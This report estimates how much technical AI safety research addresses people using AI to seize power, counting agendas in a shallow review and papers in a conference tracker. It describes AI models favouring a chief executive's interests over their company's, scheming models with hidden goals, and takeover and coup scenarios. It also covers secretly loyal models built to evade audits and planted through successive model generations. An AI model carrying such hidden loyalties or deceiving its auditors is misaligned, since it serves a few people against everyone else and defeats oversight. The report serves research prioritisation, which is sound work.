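# How much technical AI safety research addresses human power concentration

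## AI takeover, misuse and human power grabs: what is being counted

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems trustworthy rather than just more capable. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, methods for training models to behave as their developers intend, and tools for monitoring models in use. Most of this work has addressed the danger that an AI system escapes its developers' control or that an outsider uses one as a weapon. A smaller body of work addresses the danger that a few people, perhaps those who build or command the most capable systems, use AI to take power over everyone else. The share of the field's effort that goes to this last danger depends heavily on how one defines each danger and counts research that bears on several of them.

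### Three threats

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for themselves, acting on goals their developers did not intend. A model might develop such a goal during training, behave well in every test, and act against its operators only once armies and companies depend on it.

Misuse here means using AI to cause serious harm without aiming to rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites a 2025 case, reported by the developer Anthropic, in which attackers used the company's model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks.

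In a human power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately. If the target is a state, this is usually called an AI-enabled coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a government has centralised AI development, and the president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking capabilities to themselves. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks into the army's AI systems, disables some of them, uses the rest to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature.

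In ordinary English that president is misusing AI, and some taxonomies would classify his actions that way. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey backed by 29 governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A coup would presumably fall under malicious use, along with fraud and bioweapons.

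Misuse and power grabs are still worth separating, because the AI company can't be relied on as the defender in a power grab. Against a would-be bioterrorist, the company trains the model to refuse, filters requests and restricts access. In a power grab, the attacker may be the head of that company, or the government that would otherwise regulate it, and can order these safeguards removed. Restricting access can even make things worse, because it keeps a dangerous capability from terrorists by leaving it with a few insiders. Davidson and colleagues regard access by a single actor as the worst case for coups.

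### How a few people could seize power with AI

Davidson and colleagues, whose work the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, describe a coup in which a small group controls superhuman AI and the AI seizes power for them. This danger closely parallels AI takeover, in which a superhuman AI is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers meant to give it, and seizes power for itself. The two are most alike in how they involve deception. Researchers who study takeover worry about "scheming", in which a model comes out of training with hidden goals that nobody intended, while Davidson and colleagues worry that somebody will plant hidden goals on purpose.

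Complete success at alignment would therefore prevent AI takeover but not human power grabs, because an AI that does exactly what its controllers want would help them stage a coup if they wanted one. On their account, failure at alignment doesn't protect against coups either. A plotter might unwittingly rely on a deceptively misaligned AI, seize power, and then lose it to the AI. Only obvious misalignment would be likely to deter the plotter.

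Superhuman AI would reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed to seize and hold power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. If AI systems that obey one person replace the soldiers and officials, nobody is left to refuse. After a coup, replacing people with AI would also make strikes and civil disobedience less effective, and the new ruler could get rid of the people who had helped him.

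Some coups, though, have needed very few people. Hadshar, who also wrote 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Extreme power concentration*, gives the examples of 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Besides enough active participants, plotters also needed everyone else to stand aside. Other units may do so because they fear bloodshed, believe the coup has popular support, or cannot tell what is happening until it is over. AI could help with this too. A plotter who controlled most of an army's robots would have fewer units to persuade, and one who controlled the system that officers consult for advice could have every copy tell them at once that the coup had already succeeded.

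Someone plotting to seize power might have an enormous AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will have computing power of about $10^{23}$ operations per second by 2030. They divide this by estimates of the human brain's computing power, which range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run the equivalent of between one million and ten billion human workers. This range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but even one million workers is the size of a large national army. The AI systems could also work without sleep and would not have to be persuaded to take part.

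Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, in which AI systems put the interests of one person or small group above the law and all other duties. This can happen openly. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robots in a hurry during a crisis, and the developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots then follow some illegal orders. Deciding which should come first is hard because leaders have legitimate authority, and because the courts and the president may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis.

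A weak form of the problem may already exist. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) asked eight frontier models for investment recommendations at a fictional company, across 5,757 trials, where each investment cost money immediately and paid off later. The models tended to favour the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, even at the company's expense. Biased investment advice is far less serious than help with a coup, but reporting to the chief executive seems to have been enough on its own to produce the bias.

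Where rules forbid open favouritism, someone seeking power could use a secret loyalty, which means deliberately making a model advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to do this. In their scenario, the company replaces its engineers with AI systems, and the executive orders those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation then builds it into the next, and eventually a secretly loyal model controls military hardware. They distinguish this from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal model would serve the actor flexibly, even in situations the actor never foresaw. When they wrote, they judged that giving a prominent model such a loyalty unnoticed would be very difficult, because it took a great deal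 of technical work and because the deceptions that researchers could train into models were basic and easy to discover. They expected the automation of AI research to remove much of that difficulty.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, meaning that only a few people can use the AI capabilities that would matter most for seizing power, such as weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Few organisations can afford to build frontier models. A government might merge them into one project, or a company whose AI does its AI research might pull far ahead of its rivals. A few executives or officials in the leading organisation could then reserve the best system for themselves, citing security. In one scenario, a company automates its entire staff, earns trillions of dollars and builds a vast industrial base. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the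 company's robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties more dangerous, because a person with much better AI than the auditors can hide such loyalties from them.

All of this concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in the relevant fields, and the evidence is mostly scenarios and historical analogy. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many powerful people would try to seize power.

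### Power without a coup

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. 80,000 Hours describes several slower, economic routes. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more and pay more tax. If AI companies came to provide most government revenue, that reason would weaken, and elections might continue while policy mainly served the companies. Alternatively, a country or company with a monopoly on advanced AI could grow faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything. This would be difficult, because the monopolist would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and stop its technology from leaking out.

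Unlike a coup, which has a culprit and is usually illegal, the economic routes to concentrated power may involve no culprit and no lawbreaking. A model that refuses illegal orders might therefore never be given one, so it is less clear what technical research could do about these routes.

Hadshar is worried about power concentration, in which a few people hold unchecked power over everyone else, whether they seized it or accumulated it gradually. The two routes can reinforce each other, since wealth buys influence that makes a power grab easier. A power grab can also fall short of that outcome. No institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so someone who seized a single government would still need to gain more power to reach it.

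The line between human power concentration and AI takeover is also blurry. Some researchers study "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence bit by bit as economies and states stop needing them. That process could end with either AI systems or a small group of humans in charge.

### The share, and two rules for counting

This report measures research on power concentration as a share of the technical AI safety portfolio, which is all research on AI systems themselves, and on tools for testing, securing or monitoring them, that aims to reduce severe risks. Casper and Mindermann group this research into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and societal resilience, and they leave out AI policy research. They also include research on harms such as chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable user's delusions. Counting such research makes the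 total larger and the share for power concentration smaller.

Excluding policy work greatly affects the count on this subject. The count includes a method for detecting secret loyalties but not a law requiring companies to use it. Many of the measures Davidson and colleagues propose are institutional, including contract terms, legislative oversight and whistleblower protection. A small share of technical research on power concentration would therefore not prove that society as a whole is ignoring the problem.

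Suppose now that the portfolio consists of projects numbered $i = 1, 2, \dots, n$. Each has an effort $e_i$, which one can measure in papers, researcher-years or dollars, and a relevance weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of that effort one is willing to credit to the problem of power concentration. Then:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i e_i}{\sum_{i} e_i}$$

The weights do most of the work, and there are two reasonable ways to set them.

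The strict rule gives a project a weight of 1 if its stated purpose is to reduce human power grabs or power concentration, and 0 otherwise. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) qualifies because the researchers studied a threat described by Davidson and colleagues, building models with secret loyalties to test whether auditors could find those loyalties. *Loyalty Capture* would probably not qualify. Its findings are relevant to singular loyalty, but the researchers describe what they found as a form of sycophancy that harms the organisations using AI.

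The broad rule counts dedicated work and gives transferable work some weight above 0. Transferable work is research done for another purpose, but its methods could also hinder a power grab. The standard example is the alignment audit, which checks a model for hidden or unintended goals. 80,000 Hours points out that such audits make it harder for either humans or AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives.

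An invented portfolio of five projects shows how far apart the two rules can land. The weight of 0.5 for transferable work is arbitrary.

| Project | Researcher-years | Weight, dedicated only | Weight, dedicated plus transferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building secretly loyal test models for auditors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Auditing models for goals that arose by accident | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Protecting model weights and training code from tampering | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
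| Blocking requests for help with biological weapons | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Making models more truthful about their own mistakes | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The total effort is 20 researcher-years. Under the strict rule, the share is 1/20, or 5%. Under the broad rule, it is (1 + 2 + 1.5)/20, or 22.5%. Giving the two transferable projects full credit would raise it to 8/20, or 40%. Counting projects instead of researcher-years would raise the strict share to one in five, or 20%, because the only dedicated project is also the smallest.

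Both rules have drawbacks. The strict rule gives a clear test, but it excludes an audit technique developed for another purpose, even though the technique would catch a secret loyalty. The broad rule includes that technique, but somebody has to guess how much weight to give it. The guess also depends on facts outside the laboratory. Security that keeps out foreign hackers may not stop a chief executive with full permissions, and an audit does little to constrain someone who can rewrite the auditor's report.

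Some safety research might help a usurper, and the formula cannot subtract for this because its weights run from 0 to 1. Better methods for making models obey their controllers help whoever controls the models. Tighter security at AI companies slows the spread of capabilities and so concentrates them somewhat, as 80,000 Hours concedes, although it expects the overall effect on power concentration to be good. The formula measures how much attention the problem gets, which could rise without the danger falling.

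## Counting research agendas

The simplest way to fill in the formula is to count each research agenda as one project and assume every project receives the same effort. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of an annual survey, sorts about 800 links to papers and posts into roughly 70 agendas. Between 0% and about 7% of those agendas concern power concentration, depending on how one reads the survey's labels, and none is dedicated to it.

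### How the shallow review is made

Arb Research is a small research group, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) paid for the 2025 edition. The review is shallow, as its title suggests. The reviewers say they lack specialist knowledge of almost all the work they cover, and they spent about two hours on each entry, up from about one for the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024).

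The team collected every arXiv preprint whose title or abstract contained "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and everything by about 120 safety researchers. They added all posts on the Alignment Forum and posts about AI on LessWrong, two websites where much of the field publishes informally. They also used other people's reading lists, some conference pages and a year of Twitter. A language model filtered more than 3,000 links and suggested an agenda for each. The team then went through the filtered links by hand, showed a draft of about 80 pages to ten friends in the field, and asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

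An agenda in this scheme is a cluster of papers and organisations with similar methods or aims, or sometimes just the same leaders. A typical entry summarises the work, explains how it is supposed to reduce risk, and lists some of the people, critics, funders and publications. Most entries also include an estimate of staff in full-time equivalents, where two half-time workers count as one.

Agendas differ greatly in estimated staff, which a count of agendas doesn't show. *Human inductive biases*, the search for parallels between how people and neural networks learn, has an estimated four staff. The group of agendas on iterative alignment, the everyday work of adjusting a model's outputs through training and prompting, has more than 500 "in some sense". Many of the estimates are also very rough, such as 10 to 100 for monitoring a model's written reasoning and 5 to 50 for AI control, which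 is research on getting useful work safely out of models that may be attempting sabotage.

### What the scope leaves out

Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work to stop future AI systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". This definition excludes a coup in which a chief executive uses obedient AI to take over a country, because the executive intends the effect. The review therefore doesn't cover such coups, even if technical research might help prevent them.

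The reviewers also exclude misuse, policy, strategy, societal resilience and "indirect risk". They exclude highly secure data centres too, although good security could stop an insider from tampering with a model.

The word "unintended" leaves some room for argument because it depends on whose intentions count. If one executive plants a secret loyalty in a model, everybody else at the company would presumably regard it as unintended, so research on detecting it might qualify. But the definition also explicitly includes research on making models follow instructions, which could help someone trying to seize power.

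Scope can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers exclude misuse in the same sentence as policy but still include a good deal of misuse research. One agenda, with 10 to 50 staff, tests whether models can help make biological and chemical weapons. Another, with more than 100, develops safeguards that detect and block harmful uses of a model. A third, with 10 to 100, aims to stop people from retraining openly released models for malicious purposes. The low ends of these estimates add up to 120 people.

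Power grabs have no comparable entry, most likely because the reviewers found little dedicated work to put in one. Their categories mostly follow the papers they collect, and they would probably have included a large cluster of papers on secret loyalties despite the scope, as they did the weapons tests. If this inference is right, a broader definition alone would probably not have turned up many more papers on power grabs.

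The review could easily have missed a small research agenda. A paper about coups or hidden loyalties might not use any of the three search phrases, and the search could miss it unless its author was one of the 120 or posted it on a forum. The reviewers used only public information, so they couldn't see what companies do privately about disloyal insiders. The edition covers the year to 30 November 2025, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the clearest example of dedicated work so far, came out after that. Arb Research itself warns against reading much into the omission of a paper.

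### Thirteen problems and 128 tags

The review contains one label that mentions concentrated power. The reviewers tagged agendas with the problems they might help solve, using a list of 13 that David Dalrymple, known as davidad, published in August 2023. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, gives the number of agendas under each problem. The problems are "orthodox" in that they belong to one view of the field, in which the main concern is superintelligent AI that escapes human control.

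| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals that a model learns in training misgeneralize in new situations | 29 |
| Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| AI systems with very different goals will all seek resources and self-preservation | 8 |
| A contained AI might escape | 8 |
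| AI systems have reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| **Fair, sane pivotal processes** | **4** |
| Humans cannot negotiate with superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Plans for preventing catastrophe may be too complex to check | 0 |
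| Total | 128 |

A pivotal process is a course of action big enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. One example might be an international project that builds safe superintelligence and uses it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Whoever ran such a project could end up with enormous power over everyone else, so the problem is to ensure that AI development is fair and doesn't "concentrate power inappropriately". Dalrymple's standard, as worded on the website, is that proposals should come as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens, meaning a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

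The four tags make up 3.1% of the 128. Goal misgeneralization accounts for 22.7% and fooling supervisors for 20.3%, each more than six times as many.

The 3.1% figure covers a problem narrower than power grabs in general: people who want to save the world should not propose a plan that makes them its rulers. The list doesn't include a coup by somebody with no interest in safety. The closest of the other 12 problems is that someone else deploys unsafe superintelligence first, but in that case the harm comes from a system that nobody can control.

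Each tag is the reviewers' "best guess" about which problems the agenda would affect if it succeeded. The strict rule goes by stated purpose, so a tag alone can't show whether an agenda meets it.

Finally, the 128 tags leave out some of the biggest agendas. More than 100 staff work on tests of model capabilities, which the reviewers left untagged in 2025. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists "none; a barometer for risk" where the equivalent entry would name a problem. Such tests might show the public that one company had pulled far ahead of the others, which would be useful for anyone worried about exclusive access. The tags don't count this toward power concentration or any other problem.

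### Is any of the four agendas dedicated work?

All four agendas with the tag are in the review's "Multi-agent first" section, which covers research on groups of people and AI systems instead of single models.

About five people work on *Aligning to context*. They think much of the field has misunderstood human values by treating them as a list of goals or preferences. They want to fit AI to a role, such as adviser or collaborator, within good human practices and institutions. The tag seems to come from the entry's remark that a correct view of values would help with several classic problems, including how to specify pivotal acts. One of the publications examines whether AI can model the moral complexity of deciding who should receive a kidney. This research is about specifying values, and preventing power concentration is at most a side benefit.

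*Aligning to the social contract*, with 5 to 10 staff, tries to derive rules for AI from liberal political philosophy. Liberals have long looked for civic principles that people can share even when they disagree about what makes a good life. The researchers hope such principles will be easier to give to a machine than a full account of human values.

Counting by agenda means classifying all eight of this agenda's publications the same way, although one is much more relevant than the agenda as a whole. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is about designing AI agents to obey human laws. An agent that refuses illegal orders, even from its owner, would be of little help in a coup. But the list also includes papers on legal personhood for AI and on commitments between strategic agents, and the entry describes the agenda as a way around the difficulty of learning values.

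The most promising candidate is the agenda *Aligned to who?*, which has 5 to 15 staff. It concerns whose values a model should have when its developers claim to be aligning it with "humanity", and it favours democratic and pluralist methods. Several of its nine publications are explicitly about power. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Rachel Kim and colleagues, works towards a measure of how much power different actors have to shape the AI ecosystem. *Democratic AI is Possible* sets out a framework of "democracy levels". *Gradual Disempowerment* is also listed, although it is only partly about power held by humans.

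Judged individually, the power index and perhaps one or two others might pass the strict rule. Other publications include a dataset for making models reflect a wider variety of preferences and a paper on approximating political neutrality. These address a different danger, that a model's values come from too few people. A model that learned its values from a representative sample of humanity could still carry out whatever its owner ordered.

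*Aligning what?*, with 5 to 10 staff, is the most abstract of the four. Its researchers think that alignment should apply to markets, cultures, institutions and the separate drives within one AI, and that studying them together will produce a mature science for managing the arrival of advanced AI. Allison Duettmann's *Multipolar AI is Underrated* appears to defend a world with many centres of power. Other listed work includes Richard Ngo's attempt at a theory of agency that works at every scale and a paper on collective intelligence. Better theory might help to explain how power becomes concentrated, but the entry doesn't list that as a goal.

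None of the four entries mentions coups, loyalty or control of AI by a small group, so under the strict rule there are no dedicated agendas.

If these agendas are counted anyway, their staff estimates add up to between 20 and 40 people. That total is probably too high, because some names appear more than once. For example, the reviewers list Tan Zhi-Xuan under both *Aligning to context* and *Aligning to the social contract*, and the AI Objectives Institute under both *Aligned to who?* and *Aligning what?*.

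### Relevant work under other labels

The tags also miss work that bears more directly on power grabs than most of what they include. The clearest case is the agenda *Model specs and constitutions*. A model specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave and whom they should obey, so it is the obvious place to forbid singular loyalty. Arb Research tagged this agenda only with the problem that values are hard to specify. The entry describes specifications as a standard for training models and measuring misalignment, and does not discuss whether the people who write them might abuse their position.

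Some individual papers relevant to power concentration are also filed under agendas without the power tag. *Agentic Interpretability*, by Been Kim and colleagues, has the subtitle "A Strategy Against Gradual Disempowerment". The reviewers filed it under practical methods for understanding the inside of models, an agenda they tagged with misgeneralizing goals and the fooling of supervisors. The same agenda contains a paper on auditing models for hidden objectives, which is similar to what an investigator would do to find a secret loyalty. The agenda on defending against poisoned training data, which is meant to stop attackers from planting backdoors, also lacks the power tag.

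The numerator contains so few agendas that small changes to it matter a good deal. Adding *Model specs and constitutions* would raise it from four to five.

The evidence also supports a lower figure than 3.1%. Three of the four agendas carry five tags each, while *Aligned to who?* carries two. Suppose that each agenda divides its effort evenly among the problems it is tagged with. The four together then contribute

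$$\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{5} = 1.1$$

agendas' worth of effort. There is no good reason to think that researchers really divide their time evenly, but it is no stranger than assuming that they spend all of it on one of five problems. Using 70 for the total number of agendas, the possible answers are as follows.

| What counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agendas whose stated purpose is to reduce power grabs or power concentration | 0/70 | 0% |
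| Agendas with the tag, dividing credit evenly among their tags | 1.1/70 | 1.6% |
| Tags | 4/128 | 3.1% |
| Agendas with the tag, in full | 4/70 | 5.7% |
| The same, plus *Model specs and constitutions* | 5/70 | 7.1% |

The 0% figure is the best estimate of the share of agendas dedicated to human power concentration. It doesn't rule out dedicated work, because a handful of papers on the topic could easily be counted under an agenda with another purpose. The higher figures are closer to the broad rule, but they leave out nearly all of the auditing and security research that might hinder someone plotting to seize power. They are better read as the share of agendas concerned with fairness and plural values.

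### How far to trust the entries

Shortly after the review came out, a reader from AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked approaches to alignment, pointed out that the entry on its work gave made-up titles for all three listed publications, although the links led to the correct papers. The entry also cited a critique that didn't exist, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with a web address containing the words "example-critique". The reader suspected that a language model had invented the titles and the critique. Arb Research has since corrected the titles and removed the critique.

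The team had used language models to extract details from web pages, sort links and format the text, and said it monitored the results closely. It told another reader that it had written all of the review itself. One published entry still contained four invented titles, which someone noticed because they happened to know the work first-hand.

Other mistakes remain. In the entry on inoculation prompting, which means asking a model to misbehave mildly in training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave elsewhere, Arb Research credits a paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. The entry on synthetic data credits a paper with the same title to Said Boulite and colleagues. The entry on the social contract includes *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, a paper about how models generalize, which also appears under training methods and has no obvious connection with civic principles.

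These errors affect a count of papers more than a count of agendas. Searching the list for words like "coup" or "power" would not give a reliable count of papers, since some titles may be wrong and many papers appear several times. But AE Studio's research, for example, existed and was roughly what the entry described, so correcting the titles would not have changed its place in a count of agendas.

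Non-specialists chose the tags after about two hours with each entry, so some may be wrong. Changing one tag would alter the total of four for fair pivotal processes by a quarter, but would hardly affect the total of 29 for misgeneralizing goals. Mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap between four and 29, though they could explain a difference between four and three or between four and six.

The editions also don't show a trend. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but Arb Research attributes this partly to a more thorough search and estimates that the field grew only about 20% a year. All four agendas with the power tag are in "Multi-agent first", which was new to the review in 2025, so a rise or fall since 2024 might reflect only the new categories.

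### International lists of research priorities

The Singapore Consensus sets out the research that experts think should be done, whereas the shallow review covers what researchers are already doing. Unlike the shallow review, it isn't restricted to unintended harm. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes. If they regarded power grabs as a major technical problem, the Consensus would be a natural place to include them.

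Power concentration is not among the three main research areas in the 2025 consensus or the four in the 2026 edition. Casper, Mindermann and their coauthors added the fourth, societal resilience, because the rise in accidents and misuse incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The headings under societal resilience are monitoring the AI ecosystem, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. Research on protecting elections or armies from a power grab could fit there, but the headings don't mention it.

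The executive summary of the 2026 edition is more specific, naming misuse, the safety of openly released models, and AI systems that resist or undermine oversight as urgent concerns. The summary for policymakers gives more detailed research priorities for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, open models and loss of control. In each case the danger comes from malicious or vulnerable users, or from AI that doesn't work as its developers intended. Neither summary lists a developer or government using well-behaved AI to seize power among its main concerns.

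The priority that comes closest to addressing human power concentration is listed under loss of control. AI companies now use AI to automate large parts of their own safety testing and oversight, and the contributors want methods for checking that this automated oversight works. These methods could help expose a secret loyalty that an executive had ordered engineers to build into an AI system, provided that someone other than the executive ran the checks and could act on the results. This counts as transferable work because the contributors say they worry that human operators will struggle to understand the system.

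The same is true of the companion report on managing AI agents. It sets out ten principles, including giving each agent no more access than it needs, making its identity traceable and keeping it under human oversight. Limited access and traceable identities would make it somewhat harder for someone plotting to seize power to use thousands of agents in secret, but human oversight would help less because that person may be the overseer.

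Open models can look better or worse depending on the threat being considered. Casper and Mindermann report estimates that models with downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. In the consensus, this is mainly a reason to worry because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, although the contributors acknowledge benefits for research. For someone who fears exclusive access, a short gap is partly good news because it limits how far one company can get ahead.

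The International AI Safety Report is a weaker guide to the share of research, because it surveys evidence about AI and its risks. The Singapore contributors call their own document its "agenda-focused complement". A long discussion of power concentration in the report would show that experts recognised the danger, but not that anyone had turned it into a technical research problem. The 2026 edition's three broad categories don't single out power concentration, and they would split it, putting a coup under malicious use and a slow economic concentration of power under systemic risks.

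## Counting published papers

A count of agendas gives the same weight to a team of four and a programme of 500. Counting papers is a more precise measure. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public database launched in July 2026, covers 2,328 safety papers from three leading machine learning conferences. It divides them into 17 subfields, none of which is about power concentration. Some of the papers may still address the subject, but probably fewer than 24, or about 1% of the total.

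### How the tracker works

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which review papers much as journals do in other sciences. The tracker covers ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Together, they accepted 55,794 papers in those years.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort every paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety, meaning work on frontier systems and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to a single subfield and scored how central safety was to it on a seven-point scale.

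| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of accepted papers grew about 25-fold, and three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026. The tracker's totals look accurate. ICLR (2026) reports 5,355 accepted papers and ICML (2026) reports 6,552 in its main track, together 72 fewer (less than 1%) than the tracker's figure for the year.

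Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. The creators searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a name on the list, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the creators could retrieve. Research on AI-enabled coups has so far come largely from specialists such as Forethought. If the newcomers mostly choose established topics, power concentration's share of the papers could fall even as the number of papers about it rises.

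### Model behaviour, misuse and everything else

The tracker's creators do not group their subfields by threat, so the three groups in this table are this report's own.

| Group | Subfields, with number of papers | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour and oversight | Interpretability 657, alignment training 457, scalable oversight 164, monitoring 53, multi-agent safety 45, scheming and deception 34, agent foundations 27, control 9, model organisms 5 | 1,451 | 62.3% |
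| Misuse | Adversarial robustness 298, red-teaming 286, safeguards 199, dangerous-capability tests 55, biorisk 3 | 841 | 36.1% |
| Policy, strategy and AI welfare | Policy and governance 26, strategy and forecasting 8, AI welfare 2 | 36 | 1.5% |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Scalable oversight means supervising models whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of idealised agents. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

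Several of these assignments are open to dispute. Adversarial robustness is probably the hardest subfield to place. Researchers try to make models withstand strange or deliberately misleading inputs, which can stop a user from tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon. But *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that robustness also makes a system less likely to behave unpredictably in a new situation, even when no one is attacking it. Red-teaming can also uncover faults unrelated to malicious users. Tests for dangerous capabilities cover both a model's ability to help design weapons and its ability to escape human oversight, for example by copying itself onto another server.

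Moving those three subfields out of the misuse group would cut it to 202 papers, or 9%, and raise behaviour and oversight to 2,090, or 90%. Monitoring and control could arguably move the other way, into misuse, because they might catch a malicious user as well as a misbehaving model. But those two subfields are small, and adding them would bring misuse to only 39%.

Interpretability matters more because it is the largest subfield. Much of it is probably basic science that isn't aimed at any particular threat. Without it, 1,671 papers remain, with 50% on misuse and 48% on behaviour and oversight. So the balance between the two big groups depends heavily on judgement. Policy, strategy and AI welfare stay at about 2% in every version of the count, and no version has a group for power concentration.

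### Where papers on power grabs might be

The classifier had to give every safety paper one of the 17 labels, so it would have put a paper about power grabs under a label for another topic. A paper that builds test models with secret loyalties could be among the five on model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw for others to study) or the 34 on scheming and deception. A paper on law-following AI could be under policy and governance or among the 457 on alignment training.

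A classifier is likely to file some papers on power concentration under other topics because of how researchers describe their work. *Loyalty Capture*, for example, presents the models' bias towards the chief executive as a new kind of alignment failure. A classifier that read only the abstract could reasonably file the paper with other research on model behaviour.

The model might also have excluded a paper when it first sorted papers into four classes. It could easily have classed research on who gets to choose an AI system's values as ethics and fairness, which the tracker doesn't count among its 2,328 safety papers.

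We would learn more from searching the titles and abstracts than from the subfield table. The creators offer a public search page, but their summary gives no counts for "coup", "power concentration", "loyalty" or "law-following". Someone would still have to read the search results. A search for "coup" could also return "coupled", a common word in technical abstracts. "Loyalty" would match *Loyalty Capture* if a conference accepted it, although that paper probably fails the strict rule. "Power-seeking" usually refers to AI systems, not people. The searches could also miss a paper on uncovering planted goals, which might be very useful against a secret loyalty but contain none of the search terms.

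Probably less than 1% of the papers at these conferences are dedicated to human power concentration, and there may be none. A share of 1% would take 24 papers, almost as many as there are on all of policy and governance and nearly five times as many as on model organisms. It may be fairer to count only the 1,743 papers from 2025 and 2026, because Davidson and colleagues didn't publish their account of AI-enabled coups until April 2025. Reaching 1% of those would take 18 papers. Even this smaller set includes many papers that must have been finished before the account came out, since conferences close submissions months before they meet. The estimate is an informed guess about a young topic, made without reading the papers, and a careful search could overturn it.

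### Errors in the labels

The creators adjusted the classifier's instructions until they thought the results were fair, and they publish its reasoning for every paper. They don't give an error rate, but they warn that the boundary between safety and neighbouring classes, such as truthfulness and fairness, is fuzzy.

Even a low error rate could matter, because safety papers are a small minority. The classifier put more than 53,000 papers outside the safety class. If it wrongly labeled 1% of non-safety papers as safety papers, the tracker would have more than 500 false entries, over a fifth of its total. The classifier would also miss some real safety papers, so the total might be too high or too low.

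As with Arb Research's tags, mistakes matter most for the smallest topics. If four papers were dedicated to a topic and the classifier put two of them under ethics and fairness, a search of the safety papers would miss half of them.

The creators considered scoring each paper for its relevance to existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, but decided against it because language models judged this badly and even people could disagree. Judging whether a paper helps against power grabs would presumably be at least as hard, since the answer depends partly on who would control the method. Without such a score, a narrow paper only vaguely connected to severe risks counts as much as one that addresses them directly. Excluding the less relevant papers would reduce the total and increase the share of any work dedicated to power concentration.

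### What conferences leave out

The tracker contains only papers that the main conferences accepted. ICLR and ICML each accepted about 27% of submissions in 2026, and the tracker leaves out the rest, along with workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. Its creators say a large part of AI safety research appears in those forms. They recommend treating the tracker as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not as a survey of the whole field.
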